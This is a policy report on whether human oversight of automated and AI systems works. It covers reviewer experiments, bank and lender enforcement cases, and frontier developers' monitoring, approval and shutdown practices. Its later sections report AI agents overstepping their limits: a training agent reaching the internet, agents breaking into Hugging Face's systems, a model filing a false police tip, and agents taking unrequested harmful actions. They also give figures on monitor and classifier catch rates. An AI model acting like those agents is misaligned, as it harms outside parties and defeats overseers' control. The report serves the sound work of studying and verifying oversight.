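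A much larger study looked at people overseeing a biased system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published the full report in January 2025. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Some had no AI, while others got recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

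The participants followed both systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the AI. The researchers therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Participants without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but participants overrode the AI in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. A supervisor who saw only that participants often overruled the system would have concluded that their oversight was working well.

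Evidence from ordinary medical practice is also less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared assessments for doctors. Doctors who received the assessments wrote notes practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, so there was no sign that they had copied the AI. This doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake. A study announced by RSNA (2025), a radiologists' society, found that radiologists detect breast cancer more accurately overall with AI support. As with the stroke software, better average accuracy doesn't show that they notice when the AI is wrong.

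A supervisor can't use these experiments to estimate what share of errors a particular firm's reviewers catch. The advice was wrong in 22% to 50% of the cases in the mammography studies (not counting the ten cases that built trust), the trial in Pakistan and the study of patient messages. Errors are usually rarer in practice, so the prevalence effect could make real reviewers worse at catching them than these participants were. But real reviewers may take more care because their mistakes can hurt someone.

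### Objections to seeding

Seeding would be practical at the lender. If each of the 100 invented files took an hour to prepare, the investigator would need 100 hours, half as many as for blind re-review. The four officers would need little more than an hour in total to review the extra files at their median of 40 seconds each, or 12 hours if they used the full 7.2 minutes available per file. Creating realistic medical scans would take far more effort.

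Staff may see the test as a trap. Organisations can reduce this concern by telling staff in advance that tests take place and by using the results to improve the process rather than to punish individuals. The EDPS warns against making operators scapegoats and asks organisations to investigate why the process let an error through.

Such a test is also too small to judge individual officers by. With 50 errors, each officer sees only 12 or 13, and one who catches three of 12 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere between 9% and 53%. If managers punish misses anyway, officers will protect themselves by overturning every doubtful refusal, and will also approve many of the 50 applicants the lender should have refused.

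The ethical objection is more serious in some workplaces than in others. The lender can stop a letter to an invented applicant, but a radiologist who examines an invented scan in an emergency department may keep a real stroke patient waiting. A hospital can avoid this by running the test as a simulation outside working hours. The participants will then probably be more attentive than usual because they know they are being tested, as in the human factors validation of medical devices.

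The hardest objection to answer is that the result applies only to the kinds of errors in the test. The lender's 24% could consist of very different rates:

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| A digit missing from the income; payslips show the right figure | 15 | 8 |
| Another person's debt in the file | 15 | 3 |
| A repaid debt listed as unpaid | 10 | 1 |
| A second income left out; bank statements show it | 10 | 0 |

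The officers would have caught 53% of the errors if the investigator had used only missing digits, and none if the investigator had used only missing incomes. To choose a realistic mix, the investigator can start from mistakes the system is known to have made, such as those revealed by blind re-review or successful complaints. This still leaves out undiscovered errors.

The known errors should include omissions, which tests of AI reviewers suggest are hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well.

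*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI systems that check medical notes against the conversation between doctor and patient. One checker flagged only 16.4% of the notes that had an omission. Checking worked better when the AI first listed the facts from the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the best method caught only a little over a third of the notes with omissions at a usable rate of false alarms. Human reviewers may also overlook omissions, since a missing fact gives them nothing to look at. A list of facts to check might help them too.

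Seeded errors also can't reveal bias that is visible only across many cases. In a University of Washington experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants followed biased AI recommendations 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Choosing any three of these four was defensible, so no single choice contained a mistake a reviewer could have caught. To find this bias, an investigator has to compare how often candidates of different races get an interview.

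## Finance cases in which the human review failed

A firm that finds that its own reviewers miss errors may have to hire more people, slow its business down or tell its supervisor. Four enforcement cases from finance show how firms behaved while the review they relied on was failing.

Only one of the four, the student lender Earnest, used what the authorities call AI. U.S. Bank and Coinbase had software that raised an alert when a transaction met programmed conditions, and Citigroup had an order system with fixed limits. But their reviewers had much the same job as people who oversee AI, because they had limited time to decide whether to act on a machine's output. Understaffing, badly designed screens and managers who dislike bad news hamper review whatever the software. AI can make the job harder, since a reviewer can look up the rule behind an alert but often can't find out why a model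 refused a loan.

### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

At U.S. Bank, software called Searchspace generated alerts about possible money laundering. Investigators reviewed the alerts and reported suspicious transactions to the authorities. The bank also checked a sample of transactions that fell below the threshold for an alert.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces the law that requires such reports. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from at least 2009 until July 2014 the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month and capped the alerts from the six searches that generated the most. This let the bank manage with 30 investigators in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets. An employee noted that the number of alerts staff worked on depended increasingly on staffing levels alone,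 and called this "a risk item."

Another setting blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious its new activity looked. A limited 2013 review found that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating in just three of the searches.

The bank's own tests had already shown that the limits were excluding a lot of suspicious activity. In November 2011, its staff concluded that about half of the transactions they had sampled just below the limits over the past year had led to a report. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps for another two years.

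Senior staff knew about the risk. In December 2009, the officer in charge of anti-money laundering told the chief compliance officer that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". The anti-money laundering officer also warned that a regulator could easily argue that the test results called for more alerts.

In 2008, OCC examiners found that the bank had not properly validated Searchspace. In 2010, they found that it had, but that the validator was also responsible for running the system. The system's manager still wrote the validations after that, but had a colleague read and sign them, assuring him that he wasn't validating anything. The manager told him that regulators might one day force the bank to pay for a proper outside review, but "until we are forced to go there", the colleague was sufficient.

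The OCC also warned the bank several times not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff. But compliance employees, largely on the chief compliance officer's instructions, disclosed weaknesses only in response to specific requests, so the OCC might have uncovered the caps earlier if it had asked for the results of the below-the-line tests and why they had stopped. The CEO was also poorly informed, because the chief compliance officer removed the references to alert caps from a presentation that staff had prepared for the CEO in 2013.

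The bank later re-examined several six-month periods to find out what it had missed. It filed 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of suspicious activity, and 1,528 of them resulted from the alert limits. The true number is higher because the bank re-examined only part of the period. A consultant looked at 68 accounts that the limits had kept from investigators in 2013 and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%.

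The OCC issued an order against the bank in October 2015, and FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million in February 2018. FinCEN, the Justice Department, the OCC and the Federal Reserve together imposed $613 million in penalties, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. In its order, FinCEN prescribed no specific fixes and credited the bank with significant investments in staff and technology.

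In March 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that FinCEN had never before penalised a bank compliance officer for such a failure. It makes sense to hold a senior manager responsible, because the investigators could work only on the alerts that reached them. The fine was tiny compared with what the bank paid, but shareholders bear the bank's penalties, and a manager deciding whether to ask for more staff may worry more about a personal fine. However, it came almost eight years after the bank stopped its tests, which is slow for a deterrent.

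### Coinbase's contractors

Coinbase runs a cryptocurrency trading platform with more than 100 million users. Unlike U.S. Bank, it didn't cap its alerts, so unreviewed alerts built up in a backlog that could be counted.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2023) describes how Coinbase fell behind on reviewing alerts. The department, which licenses Coinbase, found serious deficiencies in the company's compliance work in a 2020 examination. Coinbase hired a consultant and adopted a repair plan, but its business grew much faster than its compliance staff could handle. In November 2021, it processed 25 times as many transactions as in January 2020. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old.

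Coinbase told the department that it could clear the backlog by the end of February 2022 and hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to do so. In April, it reported that the backlog was gone, and an examiner who only counted open alerts would have reached the same conclusion.

But much of the contractors' work was poor. The training was inadequate for so many people, and Coinbase did not properly track who attended. The contractors' organisations were supposed to check the work, but their checks did not always meet Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing the checks.

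In July, an outside audit firm reported on three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the alerts it sampled failed the quality check. For one contractor and one kind of alert, 96% of the 186 alerts sampled failed. If the auditors picked those alerts at random, the true failure rate is very unlikely to be below 92%. A second contractor had a 73% failure rate for one kind of alert.

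A failed check means the review was poor, but the customer may have done nothing wrong. However, the department found examples of possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase had at first missed because of the backlog.

The contractors probably had enough time. The backlog of 100,000 alerts came to about 100 per person for 1,000 people over several months, although new alerts kept arriving. Hiring had largely solved the shortage of reviewers, but they still lacked competence and supervision.

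Coinbase's internal quality reviews had revealed serious problems by March 2022, a month before it reported success. It didn't tell the department until July, although it had agreed in February to accept an independent monitor chosen by the department. It then had to review about 52,000 of the alerts a second time.

In January 2023, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance within two years. The department must approve the spending plan and may claim any money left over. It gave Coinbase credit for cooperating when it set the penalty. The department also extended the monitor's work by at least a year. This remedy is harder to fake than a new policy because the monitor can check from inside the firm whether the reviews have improved.

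### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup's London trading business, Citigroup Global Markets, several people could stop a mistaken order. The order system warned traders about unusually large trades, and two teams monitored orders after traders sent them.

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the dollar value field, creating an order for $444 billion. The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected except for the minus sign.

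The system then showed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Some were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and these stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader dismissed all the others, which were soft blocks, with one click and without scrolling through the list. At two seconds per line, reading the full list would have taken about 24 minutes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning about the total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing data.

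The design of the list only partly explains the failure. A final window showed the correct total for the remaining shares, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". Habit may have played a part, since people who often see false warnings learn to dismiss them. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that warnings often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

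The two monitoring teams also failed to catch the order in time. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. Within seconds, 284 alerts about large orders appeared on the monitoring screen, but the replacement desk escalated none of them. It called trading desks and consulted newswires to find out why the market was falling, without realising that Citigroup's own order might be the cause. The second team's software had filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

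The trader who sent the order noticed the mistake about 14 minutes later. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European stock indices had briefly dropped. Citigroup lost $48 million. Automatic controls limited the damage more than the people watching the screens did, by suspending most of the remaining orders.

The regulators used computer logs to reconstruct the incident almost second by second. Older documents showed that Citigroup had known about part of the problem. In August 2020, its internal auditors had found that managers of other desks using the same order system did not monitor whether traders were overriding warnings appropriately. The auditors warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market.

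The Prudential Regulation Authority had also privately criticised Citigroup's controls several times since 2018. Unlike U.S. Bank, which hid its problems from its regulator, Citigroup reported regularly on its repairs. It fixed a significant majority of the issues that its auditors and compliance staff had found, but not the lack of a control that would have stopped this order.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The Prudential Regulation Authority also required an outside expert to review the firm's trading controls. Citigroup made the most urgent repairs within 11 days. It added a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion, a control its New York desk had had since 2013, and tightened several other automatic limits.

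These quick repairs relied on automatic limits and required little more from the traders. That is sensible for mistakes so large that no trader could have a reason to proceed. But $4 billion is still about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so someone has to catch the smaller mistakes, and they need readable warnings to do so.

### Earnest's discretionary overrides

Earnest lends to students and refinances their loans. It used AI models to recommend whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the models' recommendations.

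The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement between Earnest and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that Earnest did not follow this policy. Until 2018, ordinary underwriters could override the model on both approvals and interest rates. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for instance, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice of recording them. Earnest denies the allegations and settled to avoid a lawsuit.

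These underwriters did not show automation bias in the cases they changed, but their influence over the AI system's decisions did not necessarily improve those decisions. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. A data protection authority that checked only whether people could influence the decisions would still have been reassured.

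According to the Attorney General, Earnest also designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its underwriters' earlier refinancing decisions, which she considered arbitrary and unfair. If underwriters' habits shape a model, later underwriters are less likely to notice its mistakes, because its recommendations will look normal to them.

An examiner who read only Earnest's refusal letters might also have concluded, wrongly, that a person had understood each decision. When the software could not generate the specific reasons that the law requires, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant, without any insight into the model. Employees who refused applicants themselves had to choose reasons from a menu, and if the real reason wasn't on it, they picked another.

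Some of these problems showed up in internal messages, and others in differences between the written policies and what staff did. One policy required written certification that any new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any certifications.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement also covered allegations of discrimination against Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, so the amount doesn't show what a lender would pay for uncontrolled overrides alone.

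The settlement requires Earnest to train its underwriters in fair lending law, control their overrides, review their decisions every year and keep a record of each decision for at least four years. Earnest must also keep records of the model's prediction for every application, how it used that prediction, and whether the borrower repaid. With these records, an investigator could calculate override rates and check whether the overrides that led to loans were sound, much as EU supervisors can under the rules for banks' credit ratings.

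However, the rules on underwriters apply only "to the extent Earnest engages in Judgmental Underwriting". Earnest could also comply by automating every underwriting decision, provided it tests the models for discrimination and meets the other conditions. The Attorney General aimed to ensure fair lending and did not require human decisions.

### What the firms already knew

In three of the four cases, employees or internal auditors had recorded an important weakness before the authorities acted. These records came from below-the-line tests at U.S. Bank, quality reviews at Coinbase and internal audits at Citigroup. The fourth firm, Earnest, allegedly never tested its underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems. It is therefore often quicker for supervisors to ask for a firm's internal tests than to start with new ones.

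Understaffing was harder to see at U.S. Bank than at Coinbase, where a backlog showed that there were too few reviewers. U.S. Bank capped alerts at a number its investigators could handle. A supervisor should be suspicious if the number of alerts stays the same while the business grows. At Citigroup, a post on the team that monitored the desk's orders had been vacant for a year, despite efforts to fill it. The vacancy mattered little on most days but left the desk without experienced cover during a holiday.

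Firms can fail to pass on bad news even when nobody means to deceive the supervisor. Orrick's *NYDFS announces $48.5M settlement over anti-money laundering deficiencies* (2025) describes a later New York case, in which a virtual currency company failed to escalate warning signs to its senior managers and board. Directors who never hear about a problem will give a supervisor honest but wrong answers, so the supervisor also has to talk to the people who handle the alerts.

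Those people may not have put their concerns in writing. In December 2012, U.S. Bank's new anti-money laundering officer emailed the chief compliance officer about poor monitoring of money transfers. The chief compliance officer dismissed the concerns and reprimanded him for putting them in an email. Earlier memos survived and became evidence, but an employee reprimanded this way will probably raise the next problem in conversation.

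### Why four cases can't give a failure rate

These cases show how human review can fail, but not how often it does. Regulators choose which cases to pursue and tend to pick serious ones. Most examination findings stay confidential, so nobody outside the agencies can count the banks that had sound reviews or fixed bad ones without publicity.

The selection may also make private supervision look less effective than it is. The public learned about the OCC's early findings at U.S. Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority's private criticism of Citigroup only because human review at both firms went on to fail. If similar criticism persuaded another bank to hire more investigators, there would be no penalty and no public order describing the criticism.

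Some bad reviews will never lead to a case because the firm keeps no evidence of them, so the public cases may leave out the firms with the weakest records. U.S. Bank's test results helped to prove that it knew its caps were causing it to miss suspicious transactions. A bank that had never run such tests might have missed just as many, but the authorities would have found this harder to prove.

The number of cases also depends on politics. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as the latest example of states acting after the federal government scaled back enforcement. A fall in federal cases could therefore mean either that lenders have improved or that fewer officials are investigating them.

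Public orders also come late, as the dates in these cases show.

| Firm | Early sign of the problem | Public penalty or settlement |
|---|---|---|
| **U.S. Bank** | Memo about overworked staff and test results, December 2009 | February 2018 |
| **Coinbase** | Company knew of some compliance weaknesses by 2018 | January 2023 |
| **Citigroup** | Internal audit found that nobody monitored overrides on other desks, August 2020 | May 2024 |
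| **Earnest** | Underwriters overrode the model without the required approval until 2018 | July 2025 |

The gap ranges from just under four years to more than eight. If it is similar for the AI systems that banks introduced in 2025 and 2026, the first public orders about human oversight of those systems may not appear until around 2030. By then, the banks may have replaced the systems several times.

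## What frontier AI developers claim and who can verify it

The public knows how human review failed at U.S. Bank and Citigroup because authorities could read those firms' internal records. Most of what the public knows about human oversight at frontier AI developers comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a lot about the subject, some of it unflattering, but each company decides what to leave out.

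Many of frontier AI developers' claims about human oversight concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or using websites. The developer's customers, engineers or executives may oversee an agent, and the evidence about each group is very different.

### Users who approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user by default to approve every command and file change, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. In principle this is strict oversight, because a person can stop each action before it happens.

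Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on how users handle permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are routine and harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do disagree with it when they stop to read. Some of those rejections may only mean the user wanted something else.

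Many users no longer approve each action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the software not to ask again about commands. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had set up standing permissions, many of which were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test to find out whether people notice danger in the approval requests they receive. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

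Each of 1,053 testers saw a single dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear, probably contributed to the low rate. Anthropic's classifier, which checks each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

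The published numbers also show that a human reviewer would have added little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of them, about 5%. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, 0.6 percentage points more of the total than the classifier alone.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. It reports that business users of the automatic check ship about 25% more code changes. The testers also had less to lose than a programmer working on a real project. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automatic check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their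 own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

On 14 August, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes users' inattention to "approval fatigue". The company has in effect withdrawn its claim that a person approves each action, and DLA Piper expects British employers to do much the same with their hiring software. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will do this well, although a programmer who makes one such change a week may read more carefully than one who has just answered 50 requests.

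### Staff who respond to alerts

OpenAI acknowledges that agents take too many actions during a model's training for people to review each one, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company gives the example of a research project in which 10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem. It therefore relies on software to monitor the agents and on staff to follow up on what the software flags.

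OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists four automated layers that come before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. This monitoring covers all internal uses in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But OpenAI's staff are in roughly the same position as U.S. Bank's investigators, who could review only the alerts that reached them, so a person may not have looked at a particular action even though the software monitors all these uses.

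In August, OpenAI made a claim about this process that was specific enough to test. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and that a training run would stop if staff could not clear the alert in that time.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The software raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

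Auditors would say that the automatic stop was part of the design but failed in operation. It was also the safeguard against slow human decisions, so when it failed, stopping the run depended entirely on the staff. An investigator would want to know what they did after acknowledging the alert. They might have been studying the agent's behaviour, waiting for someone with authority, or assuming the run had already stopped.

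OpenAI published its account of the incident within a week. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering it otherwise.

Anthropic took much longer, two months, to detect and report an incident in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the delay "unacceptable". That month Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. The company considered their impact minimal.

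The false tip is evidence against any claim that people promptly follow up on Claude's actions, at least in that kind of use, but it doesn't show where the process failed. Monitoring software may have missed the action, staff may have ignored an alert, or they may have known for weeks before telling the police. A supervisor could find out by asking for the dates of the first alert, the first human review and the decision to notify the police. The FDA did something similar when it compared when iRhythm learned of two deaths with when it reported them.

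The police were also unlikely to discover the error, because the tip had gone to spam. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Citigroup's hard blocks on huge orders, the suspension prevents many mistakes without requiring anyone to notice them.

### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI's most precise claim is about stopping its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, sets out the safeguards OpenAI uses from training to release, including a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and output also stops if the system itself goes down.

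As 日本時事新聞 explains, the stop works through the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if individual researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs. The delay occurs because the software temporarily stores its permission to run a model. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

A supervisor could check the claimed 35-second stopping time by choosing a job without warning, ordering a stop and timing it. One success would prove little about the system's reliability, but a failure would be hard to explain away.

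OpenAI's 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene. In September, about two and a half hours passed between the alert and the stop. The new system would have made almost no difference if staff spent most of that time deciding, but it might have solved the problem if they decided quickly and then struggled to end the run. The figure therefore supports a claim about OpenAI's equipment but is little evidence of how the people who have to use it will perform.

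The system also covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. Stopping a model that the public already uses may be much harder. According to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, large models run in data centres around the world built to keep working when one part fails, and a developer may not control all of them.

On 18 September, California's governor signed an executive order in favour of a kill switch for frontier models, which officials would have to test regularly, Stan reports. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A competing Senate bill would leave that decision to the companies, but a senator blocked it in September. The difference matters for verification because an official who can order a shutdown can also find out whether it works.

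### Engineers who check AI-written code

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The AI share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported that, according to Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company presented this as evidence that AI was not yet speeding up its own development. The figure does not show how closely humans oversaw the work. An engineer may "steer" an agent by rewriting half of its code or by telling it to try again, and one who helps an agent finish a task has not necessarily checked the result for mistakes.

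Someone may still have looked at the other 12%, because an agent could complete a change alone and then have to wait for an engineer's approval before the code goes into use. To verify Google's claim, an investigator would have to look at the approvals, how long they took and how often engineers sent code back.

Human reviewers are likely to run short of time as AI speeds up coding. Google had agents and developers work together on one complex code migration and finished it six times faster than it could have a year earlier. If the same engineers had to review all the code from such a project at that pace, they would have a sixth of the time for each change. Google could avoid this by assigning more reviewers or by closely reviewing only the riskiest changes, but with the second approach, a statement that humans review the code would mean less than before.

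Some claims are too general to check. In its annual report on responsible AI, Google (2026) says that its "world-class human experts provide the critical oversight for our most advanced systems". A supervisor would first have to ask who these experts are, which decisions they review and whether they can stop anything.

### Executives who decide on release

Developers also claim that people decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

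The advisory group resembles a bank's model validators, since it can object but executives decide. A supervisor would therefore want a list of the group's recommendations that shows which ones the leadership rejected. These records should be easy to find because there are few major releases, whereas an agent's user may approve hundreds of commands a day.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Its November document requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage. This is a weaker commitment than requiring the group to examine all of them.

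The company has delayed or abandoned some training, which suggests that its safety staff have influence. In August it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. After the September incident it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved. Giving up weeks of work is better evidence of that influence than a flow chart of company procedures. However, these decisions concerned training, and the company made them after things had gone wrong. They don't show what its leaders do when advisers object to a product that is ready to sell.

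Executives also need good information. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

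*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers' commitments were often so vague that it was difficult to determine whether the companies had kept them. The study scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study assessed only documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

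### Authorities that can demand evidence

Several authorities can compel a frontier AI developer to provide information or can penalise false claims, but most of their powers are new.

| Authority | Relevant power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **European AI Office** | Documents, information and access to models; the European Commission can restrict models and impose fines | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
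| **California's attorney general** | Penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk and for breaking a published safety framework | Law in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| **New York's financial regulator** | A new office to assess large developers | Law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** | Documents and testimony about unfair or deceptive practices | Has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI |

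The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. If a developer's documents don't show whether it complies, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers mainly concern documents and the model. An evaluator with access to a model can measure what it does but can't tell whether an employee read an alert about it last July. To find that out, the office would have to request the developer's internal records.

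California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. TensorFeed, a technology site, reports that the heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they implement it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Including a claim of human oversight in the framework is therefore legally riskier than leaving it out, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

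OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the document shows how its practices align with the California law and with the code of practice for general-purpose models under the AI Act. The framework applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that result from a model circumventing oversight. This limit matters because OpenAI's incidents in July and September both happened inside the company before any release.

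SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, concentrating on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A false tip to the police would probably fall outside the definition, so the law would not have shortened Anthropic's delay.

California has no examiners who regularly visit developers, but it can obtain internal documents by going to court. On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI over the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand evidence about who was watching the agents.

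New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them every year. The department, which investigated Coinbase, has experience checking whether reviewers do their jobs. But it has less leverage over the developers than it had over Coinbase, which needed a licence from the department to operate.

Illinois lawmakers have gone further on outside checks. According to CPO Magazine, they passed a bill that requires developers to have a third party audit their security safeguards every year and to report critical safety failures within 72 hours.

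The FTC can act against AI companies that deceive consumers without a special AI law. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC's powers to demand documents and testimony are similar to a bank examiner's, but it uses them for one investigation at a time. The subpoenas don't show that either company misled anyone.

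Bank examiners can ask how a bank oversees an agent it has bought that runs on a frontier developer's model, even though the April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. But they would learn little about the people at the developer who respond to alerts.

### Access that developers grant

Outsiders also gain access to frontier AI developers by agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

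The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a standard to audit against. Until then, an auditor and a company could reasonably disagree about whether a person must review every serious alert or only a sample. The companies also choose their auditors. Notified bodies for medical devices have a similar conflict of interest, but they can withhold a certificate that the maker needs to sell its product.

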